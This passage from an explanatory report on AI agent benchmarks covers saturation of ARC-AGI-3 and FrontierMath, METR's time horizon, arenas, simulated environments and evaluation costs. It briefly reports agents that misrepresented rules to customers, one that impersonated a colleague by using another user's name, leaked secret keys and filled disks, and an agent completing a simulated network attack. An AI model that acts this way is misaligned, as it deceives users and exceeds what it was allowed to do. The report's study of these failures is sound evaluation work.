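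The most widely circulated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two setups, and TNW admits that it printed the figures without a warning. In the same setup, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a gain of 55 points. The March score is slightly less comparable because ARC Prize later reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, as it mentioned in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new wording can explain little of the rise, since Opus 4.8 scored just 1.5% with it. Practice is harder to rule out, because the public games had been available for more than five months when Astra came out, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained it on games of this kind.

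OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but declines to call Astra a general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the world has neither. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which would make success there necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. No model in the table has fully achieved it.

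ARC Prize said at the launch that saturation would not prove general intelligence, which weakens any suspicion that it has moved the goalposts. It did expect efficiency in moves to keep separating people from AI, but Astra in the Provider Adapter needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Counting moves leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. Astra's Standard run cost about $475 per game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt, and the score does not reflect how much the model had learned beforehand.

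### Harder mathematics

Epoch AI deals with saturation of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, by adding harder tiers. Tier 4, the hardest, started with 50 research-level problems in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after it started, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

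The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Few people can check mathematics at this level, so mistakes are easy to miss, and a wrong answer in the key penalises models that get the problem right. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points, and two models near the top may differ by a single answer.

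Making a test harder also doesn't make it broader. Tier 4 tests the ability to answer questions that someone else has posed, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at the stage before that, deciding which ideas were worth pursuing.

FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that no mathematician has solved, so the answers can't have leaked, and any solution is useful in its own right. But the number of problems solved is hard to interpret, since some are extremely hard and others are unsolved only because few people have tried them. Each problem also works as a test only once, because after a solution is published, later models could be trained on it.

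AI systems have reportedly begun to solve much more famous problems than these. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster, describes two cases, both Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least ten million dollars. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's AI over about six weeks. Several independent mathematicians have confirmed his proof, but the prize rules require publication and two years of scrutiny.

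If the proofs hold up, they are stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any test score. But they don't help rank models, because OpenAI spent a sum that few others could match, and Alpöge supplied the initial strategy himself, so it is hard to separate the model's contribution from his.

### A scale in human time

A percentage cannot go above 100, whereas a length of time has no upper limit. METR's time horizon takes advantage of this. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and uses the time that successful attempts take as each task's length, or estimates the length if nobody has timed it. It then runs a model on each task several times and marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

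chance of success = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and σ is the same logistic function that Ho and colleagues use for their capability scale. A program finds the values of b and h that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen.

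Suppose that h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6. The model then has a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 23% for a four-hour task. Its success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 12 minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on one-hour tasks.

Locating h requires tasks well above it as well as below it. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. For a very capable model, the estimate depends on those few tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape where there are no tasks to check it against. If a model solved 3 of the 5, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers any higher figure unreliable with its current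 tasks.

In practice, the longest tasks in the collection set the scale's maximum, and adding longer ones means paying experts for days of work on each. The unit makes a score easier to understand, but it doesn't make the tasks more realistic. METR's maintainer study showed that the horizon can be several times shorter when people judge the work instead of an automatic grader.

### Users who bring their own tasks

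Arenas let the public choose the tasks. People come to a website with something they want done, an AI model does it, and the site ranks models on what happens in these sessions, including the users' votes. New tasks keep arriving, and nobody chose them because they were easy to grade. Arena, a company that runs such rankings, analysed more than 1.7 million sessions in which people gave tasks to agents. Office work such as reports, planning and research made up 69.1% of the tasks, general chat 39.0% and coding 38.8%, with some tasks counted in more than one category. A typical task, such as building a simple front page for a website, takes several minutes and a handful of exchanges.

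The rankings depend on which tasks count. Claude Opus 5 on its "high" setting came first overall and for work, but GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on code. Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall and third for chat, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked more than twenty places lower on chat than on code. So the overall order reflects the mix of people who use the site. For example, one model might satisfy 70% of users with work tasks and 50% with chat, while another satisfies 60% and 65%. If 70% of the tasks are work and the rest are chat, the first model wins by 64% to 61.5%, but if only 40% are work, it loses by 58% to 63%.

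Arena describes the tasks in some detail but not the people who set them. These users chose to use the site, and a hospital or a bank would probably not send its confidential work there. A very large number of sessions reduces random error but does not make the users more typical.

Arena's users grade the work they request, and they may not be able to tell good work from bad. One sample request is for a report on systems that test thermal insulation, with case studies, and another is for new and promising approaches to chronic fatigue syndrome. People who need such a report often lack the knowledge to check it, and may prefer the one that reads well and has a confident tone. The maintainers in METR's study could see that a repair left the bug in place, but a user whose new app opens and looks right might not discover a bug for weeks.

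Arena also found that people stay longer with some models than with others. It limits its cost figures to the first three tasks of a session so that longer sessions don't make a model look more expensive. Longer sessions might mean that a model is more useful, or just more pleasant. A developer that trained its models to do well in such a ranking would learn to produce whatever users reward, including pleasantness.

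### A succession of targets

Each of these fixes is likely to become less useful over time, because developers can train on whatever a program can grade. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform, and that SWE-bench, ARC-AGI, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizon all received successors within two years. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people adopt it as a target.

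Even so, a sequence of tests can be informative. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, treats each version as a response to weaknesses exposed by progress on the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of the difference, but comparing the two scores still shows that skill at fixed puzzles carried over poorly to unfamiliar games, which nobody could have seen from the first score alone. The most informative results come soon after a test appears, before developers have time to practise for it.

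A sequence of tests could also help separate practice from general ability. Models that were becoming more general should start with higher scores on each new test, while models that improved only by training for each test should start near the bottom every time. The ARC-AGI series cannot settle this, because its designers aim for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). They look for tasks that current models cannot do, so the first scores will be low however general the models have become. A fair comparison would need new tests whose designers had not checked beforehand where the models fail.

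The speed of improvement is ambiguous too. Most AI approaches stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. This could be because more general models learn faster or because developers put more effort into a famous test. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. Models that have nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 will then face tasks their developers have not seen, and their scores in the first few weeks will be better evidence of general ability than their scores a year later.

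## What is a realistic evaluation environment made of?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 is a complete but very small environment. An expense claim at a real company involves email, a bank account, an awkward web form, a policy document and perhaps a colleague who is slow to reply. To test an agent on work like this, evaluators have to build all of these or find substitutes. They need a starting state (the files, accounts and history that exist before the agent arrives), working software, other people, a task and a grader. They also need a way to reset the environment so that every rollout starts from the same state.

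### One customer request from start to finish

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark whose airline tasks an agent could often pass by doing nothing, also has a retail half. For it, Yao and colleagues built an imaginary online shop with 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. The agent works through 15 tools, small programs that look up an order, for example, or cancel it. Seven of them change the shop's database. The agent also receives a policy, which sets out the rules for the shop's staff. A user simulator, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer.

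In one task, the user simulator plays a customer named Yusuf Rossi and receives an instruction that the agent never sees. Rossi has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one with no lighting. He pays attention to detail and wants to deal with everything in one go.

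The policy requires the agent to identify the customer, and to describe any change and get a clear yes before making it. The agent can use the exchange tool only once per order, so it has to get the full list of items to exchange first.

Yao and colleagues include a rollout with GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated customer, Rossi, begins by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for his email address. He would rather not give it, so he offers his name and postcode, and the agent uses a tool to find his account. When the agent asks for details, he describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the shop's keyboards, finds that the exact model is out of stock, and offers two alternatives. He picks the one with no lighting and confirms. The agent then calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. The tool records a refund of $3.17 and changes the order's status from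 "delivered" to "exchange requested".

Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets Rossi's confirmation again and makes another call to the exchange tool. The tool returns an error because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered". The agent transfers the case to a human colleague and the rollout ends.

The grader compares the final database with the correct one, in which a single exchange covers both items. Rossi's database contains only the keyboard exchange, so the agent scores 0. The full rule is

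r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is exactly right, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. Another simulated customer wants to know how much she would save in two different ways, so the agent's messages to her must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Rossi's task has no required facts.

The zero is fair in that the agent had the rule in front of it and "a couple" was a strong hint. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that Rossi approved the first exchange without knowing the rule, as a real customer might. They also say that such restrictions keep the tools simple. In a real shop, the colleague who took over could probably have added the thermostat, but τ-bench has no such colleague.

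The grader can also pass an agent that should fail. An agent that exchanged both items without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still pass, because the database would be correct.

Comparing databases works only if each request has exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction didn't specify how Rossi wanted to pay, for example, the simulator might choose a different method each time. The designers ran an agent on each task, looked for such ambiguities and rewrote the instruction until they found no more. Even so, 4 of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions. Removing ambiguity makes the grading reliable, but it also removes part of the job, since real customers are often unclear about what they want.

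### Why each part is hard to make realistic

The customer records in Rossi's shop contain little detail. A program assembled them from lists of names and streets, which is good enough for exchanging a keyboard. Office work often depends on a longer history. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent files an expense claim. The amounts are in emailed receipts and bank records, the account codes are in a guide, and some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. Names, dates and amounts have to agree across all of these, except where the designers planted a discrepancy. Companies rarely publish such material because much of it is confidential, so benchmark makers adapt real documents or invent them.

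Evaluators can install real desktop programs, but websites are harder to include. An agent using a live bank's site would move real money, and public sites change their layout or block automated visitors. OSWorld 2.0 therefore comes with 31 websites that run on the evaluators' own computers, such as MailHub in place of Gmail and TeamChat in place of Slack. The names differ from the originals partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up in the real Gmail.

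Designers mostly use language models, given a short brief, to play the other people in an environment. OSWorld 2.0 has a simulated user who answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. Real people forget things, lose patience and want something slightly different from what they asked for, and simulators reproduce this poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and found the simulated customers too cooperative.

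Finding good tasks is slow. Yuan and colleagues got good ideas from interviewing professionals, but the interviews took too much effort to repeat at scale. Questionnaires yielded few usable tasks. Language models generated many tasks quickly, but often with unrealistic files and unrelated steps combined into one task. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field from tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments with the software, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Most of the tasks therefore reflect what an informed outsider thinks an engineer or a video editor does.

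A grader for long tasks has to accept every good solution and reject every bad one, including solutions nobody thought of. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. They had two people complete each task and then ran several agents on it to find such loopholes and any good answers the grader rejected. Most of the checks are ordinary programs that inspect files and records. A language model makes the checks that account for the remaining 11.53% of the total score, such as whether an email suits the situation.

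A grader that checks only the result can also reward an agent that behaves badly along the way. Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, describe a customer-service simulator at Uber that counts records before and after each rollout to catch agents that create spurious ones. They state that agents misrepresented rules or limits in about 40% of the episodes that a result-only grader rewarded, but the case study they cite for this figure contains no data on it.

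Resetting the environment is easy if everything the agent can change is on one machine. In the original OSWorld, evaluators restore a saved copy of a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The OSWorld 2.0 websites store a separate state for each agent, so many agents can share a site without seeing one another's changes. But OSWorld 2.0 also lets agents search the open web, which evaluators can't reset.

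The environment also changes as its makers fix mistakes. Yuan and colleagues give each release a fixed combination of tasks, websites, code and machine images, and treat scores as comparable only within a release. Their results use the June 24, 2026 release. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the August 8 release and only its offline subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks, so a difference between the two papers' scores is not evidence of progress.

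### Keeping a simulated application consistent

A simulated application can look perfect without behaving like a real one. In a real application, cancelling a meeting removes it from both people's calendars, a message reaches its recipient, and a room that one guest has booked is no longer available to another. Microsoft's *Echoverse* is an attempt to build simulations that behave this consistently. It contains ten simulated applications, for banking, email, health records and so on, plus two collections of individual controls such as date pickers. Microsoft built them mainly to train agents, but they can also serve as tests.

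EchoStay, which simulates a site for booking holiday homes, has about 87 routes (the addresses through which pages and data pass) and a database of 23 tables. A booking involves search, the listing, availability and payment, which must all be consistent with each other. An automatic pipeline builds such an application by first writing claims about how it should behave, then generating the software and repairing it until every claim holds. An agent then tries each task in a browser to find any that can't be completed through the visible pages.

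Many faults still got through. In EchoStay, a broken control for the number of guests prevented correct bookings from registering. Fixing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In EchoForum, a simulated discussion site, the number of tasks solved in a group of 37 rose from 0 to 36 after repairs to the pages and faster loading. Only 34% of EchoChat's tasks could be graded because its data and grader no longer matched. Microsoft realigned them, which raised the share to 99%.

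Anyone who tested an agent on those 37 EchoForum tasks before the repair would have concluded that it couldn't use a discussion site at all. A score of zero in a simulated application is therefore weak evidence about the agent's ability until someone has shown the task can be done.

Microsoft also tested whether this depth of behaviour matters. It trained a small model either on short, self-contained tasks or on tasks whose early steps affected the later ones, then tested it on two live websites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model scored 80%, the model trained on short tasks 75%, and the model trained on the deeper tasks 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%. The direction of the results supports Microsoft's view that models learn little from shallow imitations, but the Hugging Face set has only 37 tasks, so the 17-point gain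 is about six tasks. The experiment also changed both the tasks and the simulated sites, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from consistent software.

### Four designs

Designers usually put most of their effort into making one or two parts realistic, depending on the work they want to test.

OSWorld concentrates on software. The original has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, a saved state of the machine and a script that inspects the machine at the end. The agent sees screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard. Half of the tasks take a person about two minutes or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled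 person about 1.6 hours. It adds the imitation websites, the simulated user and, in ten tasks, messages that arrive while the agent is working. The agent helps one user and otherwise works alone.

TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues published in 2024, puts the agent inside a small simulated software firm. It has 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel, and the firm runs its own servers for code, documents, project plans and chat. Language models play the colleagues, each with a name, a role and some information the agent may need. The best agent in the first results completed 24% of the tasks. In one run, an agent that couldn't find the right person in the chat program gave another user that person's name. Few firms would let a new employee do that, so the simulation's permissions were unrealistic, as were its colleagues.

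τ-bench simplifies the software to a database with a few tools and concentrates on the customer and the rules. In the original, only the agent can act on the database. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecoms company whose simulated customers have tools of their own. A customer with a faulty phone might have to change a setting that the agent can't reach, so the agent has to explain what to do and find out whether it worked. *MUA-RL* (2025) puts the number of telecoms tasks at 114. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. The tools also limit what the simulated customer can do and see, which helps keep its answers consistent with the state of the phone.

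The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure how far an agent can get through an attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete them, then raised its estimate to about 20. In its early 2026 results, the best single run completed 22 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. The network has several machines with realistic weaknesses, but nobody defends it, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms.

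| Environment | What it simulates in most detail | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop programs, websites and a user's records | Colleagues with work of their own |
| TheAgentCompany | A firm's shared tools and colleagues | Customers, and the firm's own history and politics |
| τ-bench and τ²-Bench | Customers, company rules, and a shared device in τ²-Bench | Real business software, messy records |
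| UK institute's network | Connected machines with weaknesses to exploit | Defenders, and ordinary staff using the network |

A good score in one of these environments is little evidence of how well an agent handles the parts that environment leaves out. An agent may handle τ-bench's customers well but be unable to operate a spreadsheet, or operate every program in OSWorld 2.0 but deal badly with an angry customer.

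### Full completion and partial credit

Long tasks make a simple pass or fail wasteful, because an agent that does almost everything gets the same zero as one that does nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into an average of 27 checks and reports two scores. If sᵢ is the share of credit that the agent earns on task i, between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

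binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The tasks it completed contributed 20.6 points to the partial score. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't complete, on which it earned an average of about 43% of the credit.

A partial score of 55% does not mean that the agent does 55% of the work. The finance department may return an expense claim with the wrong account code even if the other 26 details are right. The score also depends on how the designers divided the task and weighted the checks. Counting steps can overstate progress. In the UK institute's network, the run that completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) covered only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of human work (43%), because the later steps take longer.

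The two scores can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but a lower binary score (13.0% against 18.2%). With 108 tasks, chance could explain either difference. An employer who plans to check and finish the work might care more about the partial score, while one who wants to hand over the whole task would need the binary score.

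Binary scores fell steeply with task length, and none of the agents compared by length completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. But only 11.1% of the tasks that a person could finish within half an hour were easy for the agents. In one of these short tasks, a moving pop-up covers part of a travel site. The agent locates the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Yuan and colleagues consider some tasks of this kind impossible for any agent that works from separate screenshots, so failing them reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

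### Repeatability and realism

Evaluators isolate each rollout and reset the environment so they can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the agents. If one agent searched for flights on Monday and another on Friday, the second might fail only because the cheap seats had sold out. Resetting also lets evaluators measure consistency by repeating the same request many times, which real customers wouldn't do. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

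The same precautions remove much of what makes work hard. Real work changes while people are doing it. OSWorld 2.0 imitates this in a purchasing task. The manager posts budget rules in the team chat, allows an exception for one item, and later raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. Some agents missed these messages or failed to revise earlier decisions. But the designers wrote the messages in advance, and the manager never reacts to what the agent does.

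Real work also involves sharing systems with other people. Someone else in an office may be editing the same spreadsheet, or may have relied on yesterday's version, whereas each agent in OSWorld 2.0 has the email system, the spreadsheet and the bank to itself. Echoverse makes one user's actions visible to others, which is necessary for simulating shared work, but an evaluator would still have to supply other users with their own goals.

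Mistakes in real work also have lasting effects. When Yuan and colleagues looked for side effects, they found an agent that had uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret access key. Another agent detected that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, filling the disk. Resetting the test environment undoes this damage within minutes, but a company would have to replace the key and find out who had used it. OSWorld 2.0 reports such side effects separately from its main scores, so an agent can be credited with completing a task even if it did something that would get an employee into serious trouble.

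Microsoft describes its choice as trading "a little surface realism" for full control. That may be about right for a single user filling in forms. When the work involves other people, the environment loses much more than surface realism, because the missing parts are often what makes the work difficult.

Evaluators can recover some of the realism without giving up repeatable results. They could randomly vary the timing of messages, the stock in the shop or the customer's mood, and run each agent many times. Individual rollouts would differ, so evaluators would need more of them to get a stable average.

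Lasting consequences are harder to put back into an evaluation. An evaluator could give an agent a week's tasks in a row without resetting the environment, so that a file it deleted on Monday would still be missing on Thursday. But Thursday's result would then depend on Monday's, so comparing two agents as precisely as with independent tasks would take many simulated weeks.

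## What does it cost to build and run a realistic environment?

A realistic environment costs money at every stage. Someone has to write the tasks and build the software around them. To compare the agent with people, evaluators also have to pay people to do the same work. Each rollout uses paid model time and rented computers, and one rollout per task is rarely enough to show how reliable an agent is. Evaluators pay for the environment and the human comparison once, but they pay for rollouts again with every new model.

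### Building tasks and software

The best public information on prices comes from AI developers' purchases of reinforcement learning environments, which are much like the ones evaluators use. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for Epoch AI, including some at startups that sell environments and some at companies that train models. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, including its grader. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

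Copying the software used in a task costs extra. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $20,000 for a copy of one website. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office chat program. A copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over just 100, the $20,000 copy adds $200 to the cost of each task, and the $300,000 copy adds $3,000. Coding tasks often need no copy, because the environment is little more than a snapshot of a software project. This is probably one reason so many agent benchmarks are about code.

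A cheap environment can waste money if it is too buggy to use. A researcher at one AI company complained that people usually "vibe code a buggy website which isn’t useful", meaning they let an AI write it and barely check it. Faults like these kept agents from completing any of 37 tasks on Microsoft's simulated discussion site.

These prices are rough because many of the interviewees sell environments, and "task" can mean anything from a mathematics problem to hours of office work. They are also mostly prices for training environments. An employee of one startup estimated that there are 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks.

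A good evaluation task may justify a higher price than a training task. Each task in a 200-task test is worth half a point, so a few faulty ones can change how models rank. A training run with thousands of tasks can tolerate some bad ones, but they are still expensive, because developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task, according to an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments.

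Keeping tasks secret also raises their price. A task that several developers have bought for training is useless for testing their models, so an evaluator needs exclusive rights. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones.

Evaluators also need harder tasks than trainers do. A model learns nothing in training from a task it always fails, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. A test will soon saturate if it has no tasks that current models can't do. But a task that every agent fails might be impossible, and the usual check is to have a person solve it without seeing the answer.

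Few papers report how many hours their tasks took to make. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates two hours per task for Claw-Eval, a set of 104 human-written tasks for AI assistants, or 208 hours in total. Checking tasks can take longer than writing them. Two people completed each of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and the median task takes about 1.6 hours, so this step alone probably took more than 300 hours. Connecting a finished benchmark to an evaluator's own systems could take a person another week, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

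### Paying people to do the same tasks

RE-Bench is a METR benchmark of seven research-engineering tasks like those an AI developer's staff might do. Human experts made 71 attempts at these tasks, each limited to eight hours, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey by a group of evaluation researchers called the EvalEval Coalition. The attempts took up to 568 hours in total, which would cost up to $56,800 at $100 an hour, or about $8,100 per task. The $100 rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since METR paid developers $150 and $50 an hour in its two productivity experiments. The experts also used between one and six specialised processors. At the survey's rate of $2.50 an hour per processor, these would add at most $120 to the $800 in wages for an eight-hour attempt.

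The cost of human comparison rises in proportion to task length, which helps explain why METR has so few long tasks. Paying three people to attempt a 16-hour task would cost $4,800, or $240,000 for 50 such tasks. Failed attempts add to the cost because METR bases a task's length on successful attempts only. If half the people fail, it takes about twice as many attempts to get the same number of usable times.

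Evaluators can save a lot of money by using work that people have already done, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelancers' past projects. The freelancers had charged about $600 per project. Hiring three new people to do each of the 240 projects would cost about $2.1 million, at $100 an hour and an average of 28.9 hours per project. But each past project comes with only one person's work, so evaluators can't tell how much the work of competent people differs. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human repairs they reviewed, so these differences can be large.

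### Running an agent once

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives the most detailed public account of running costs. It reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each.

Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Text that the model receives has one price and text that it writes has a higher one:

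cost of a rollout = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a rollout uses 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so the rollout would cost $3.75. At the prices of Gemini 2.0 Flash ($0.10 and $0.40), it would cost 2.4 cents. An average of $1.84 is therefore a poor estimate of what any particular model will cost.

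Costs differ just as much between benchmarks. Running one agent through ScienceAgentBench, where agents analyse scientific data, cost $13 on average. Running one through Online Mind2Web, where agents use websites, cost over $450. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

Hugging Face gives the following range of costs for testing one agent once on a whole benchmark. The first four rows use the leaderboard's later results.

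| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline half | Handle customer requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repair 50 bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Complete 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need research on the web | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
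| PaperBench | Replicate 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |

In PaperBench, the agent writes the code for each paper and reruns its experiments. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 uses about $400 of model time per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading adds $66 per paper, because a cheaper language model checks the work against a long list of criteria. Most of the remaining cost is for rented processors. With o1 as the grader, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, which is twice as much as the agent's own work. Because many research groups could not afford the full benchmark, OpenAI also made a version that leaves out running the experiments. It costs about $4,200 but doesn't test whether the agent's code reproduces the results.

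More expensive evaluations do not reliably produce higher scores. On Online Mind2Web, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while one built on GPT-5 with a different scaffold cost $171 and scored 42%. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy hides these differences in cost and gives developers no reason to economise.

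Some of the money spent on evaluation yields no information about the agent. The researchers spent about $1,000 testing models on τ-bench with the benchmark's official scaffold, then had to discard the results when they discovered that the scaffold's instructions included examples from the test itself. On three other benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. Those runs also cost money, but it is hard to tell whether the agent would have succeeded without the obstacle.

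### Repeating every task

Most results on the leaderboard come from a single run because the researchers could not afford more. With one attempt at each of 50 tasks, a two-point lead is a difference of one task, and a second run could easily reverse it.

Repeating tasks also shows how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, which Yao and colleagues' pass^k measures. If an agent succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

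pass^k = (ways to choose k attempts from the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k attempts from all n)

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has 15 possible pairs of successes out of 28 possible pairs of attempts, so its pass^2 for the task is 54%. Its pass^8 is zero, because it did not succeed all eight times. Measuring pass^8 requires at least eight attempts at every task.

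GPT-4o solved about 60% of τ-bench's retail tasks in single attempts, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts at a task. This inconsistency would matter to a shop that let it answer customers, because the same kind of request arrives every day.

Running the whole leaderboard eight times would have cost $320,000 (8 × $40,000). Running a single agent on PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000. Hugging Face reports that the leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its researchers work on measuring reliability.

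Repeating tasks makes the average score more precise, but less efficiently than adding new tasks does. In Miller's worked example, eight attempts per task cut the variance by 58%, which makes the margin of error about a third smaller for eight times the running cost. Attempting 2.4 times as many tasks once each would have the same effect with less than a third as many attempts in total, but somebody would have to build the extra tasks.

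### A worked budget

The following illustrative budget is for a test of office work with 200 tasks and 20 simulated websites. It uses round numbers within or near the ranges above.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 × $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Websites | 20 × $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Human comparison | 200 tasks × 3 people × 4 hours × $100 | $240,000 |
| Total before any model runs | | $840,000 |
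| Eight rollouts of every task | 200 × 8 × $10 | $16,000 per model |

The evaluators would have to test more than 50 models before running the test cost as much as preparing it. Human work and software make up most of the cost of this kind of test, so cheaper models would hardly change the total.

The balance between preparation and running costs depends heavily on the assumptions. Replacing one of the 20 websites with a $300,000 copy of something like Slack would add a third to the cost of preparation. Paying $200 per task would save $160,000. If each rollout cost about $400, as much as a paper in PaperBench, testing a single model eight times would cost $640,000, and testing a second model would push the running costs above all other costs combined.

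At the same prices, repeating tasks costs less than writing more of them unless the evaluators test many models. Under Miller's assumptions, 480 tasks attempted once would give the same margin of error as 200 tasks attempted eight times. Writing the extra 280 tasks and timing people on them would cost $616,000 and save $11,200 in rollouts per model. The evaluators would need to test 55 models to break even, and with one attempt per task they still would not know how consistent any model was.

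### Testing on fewer tasks

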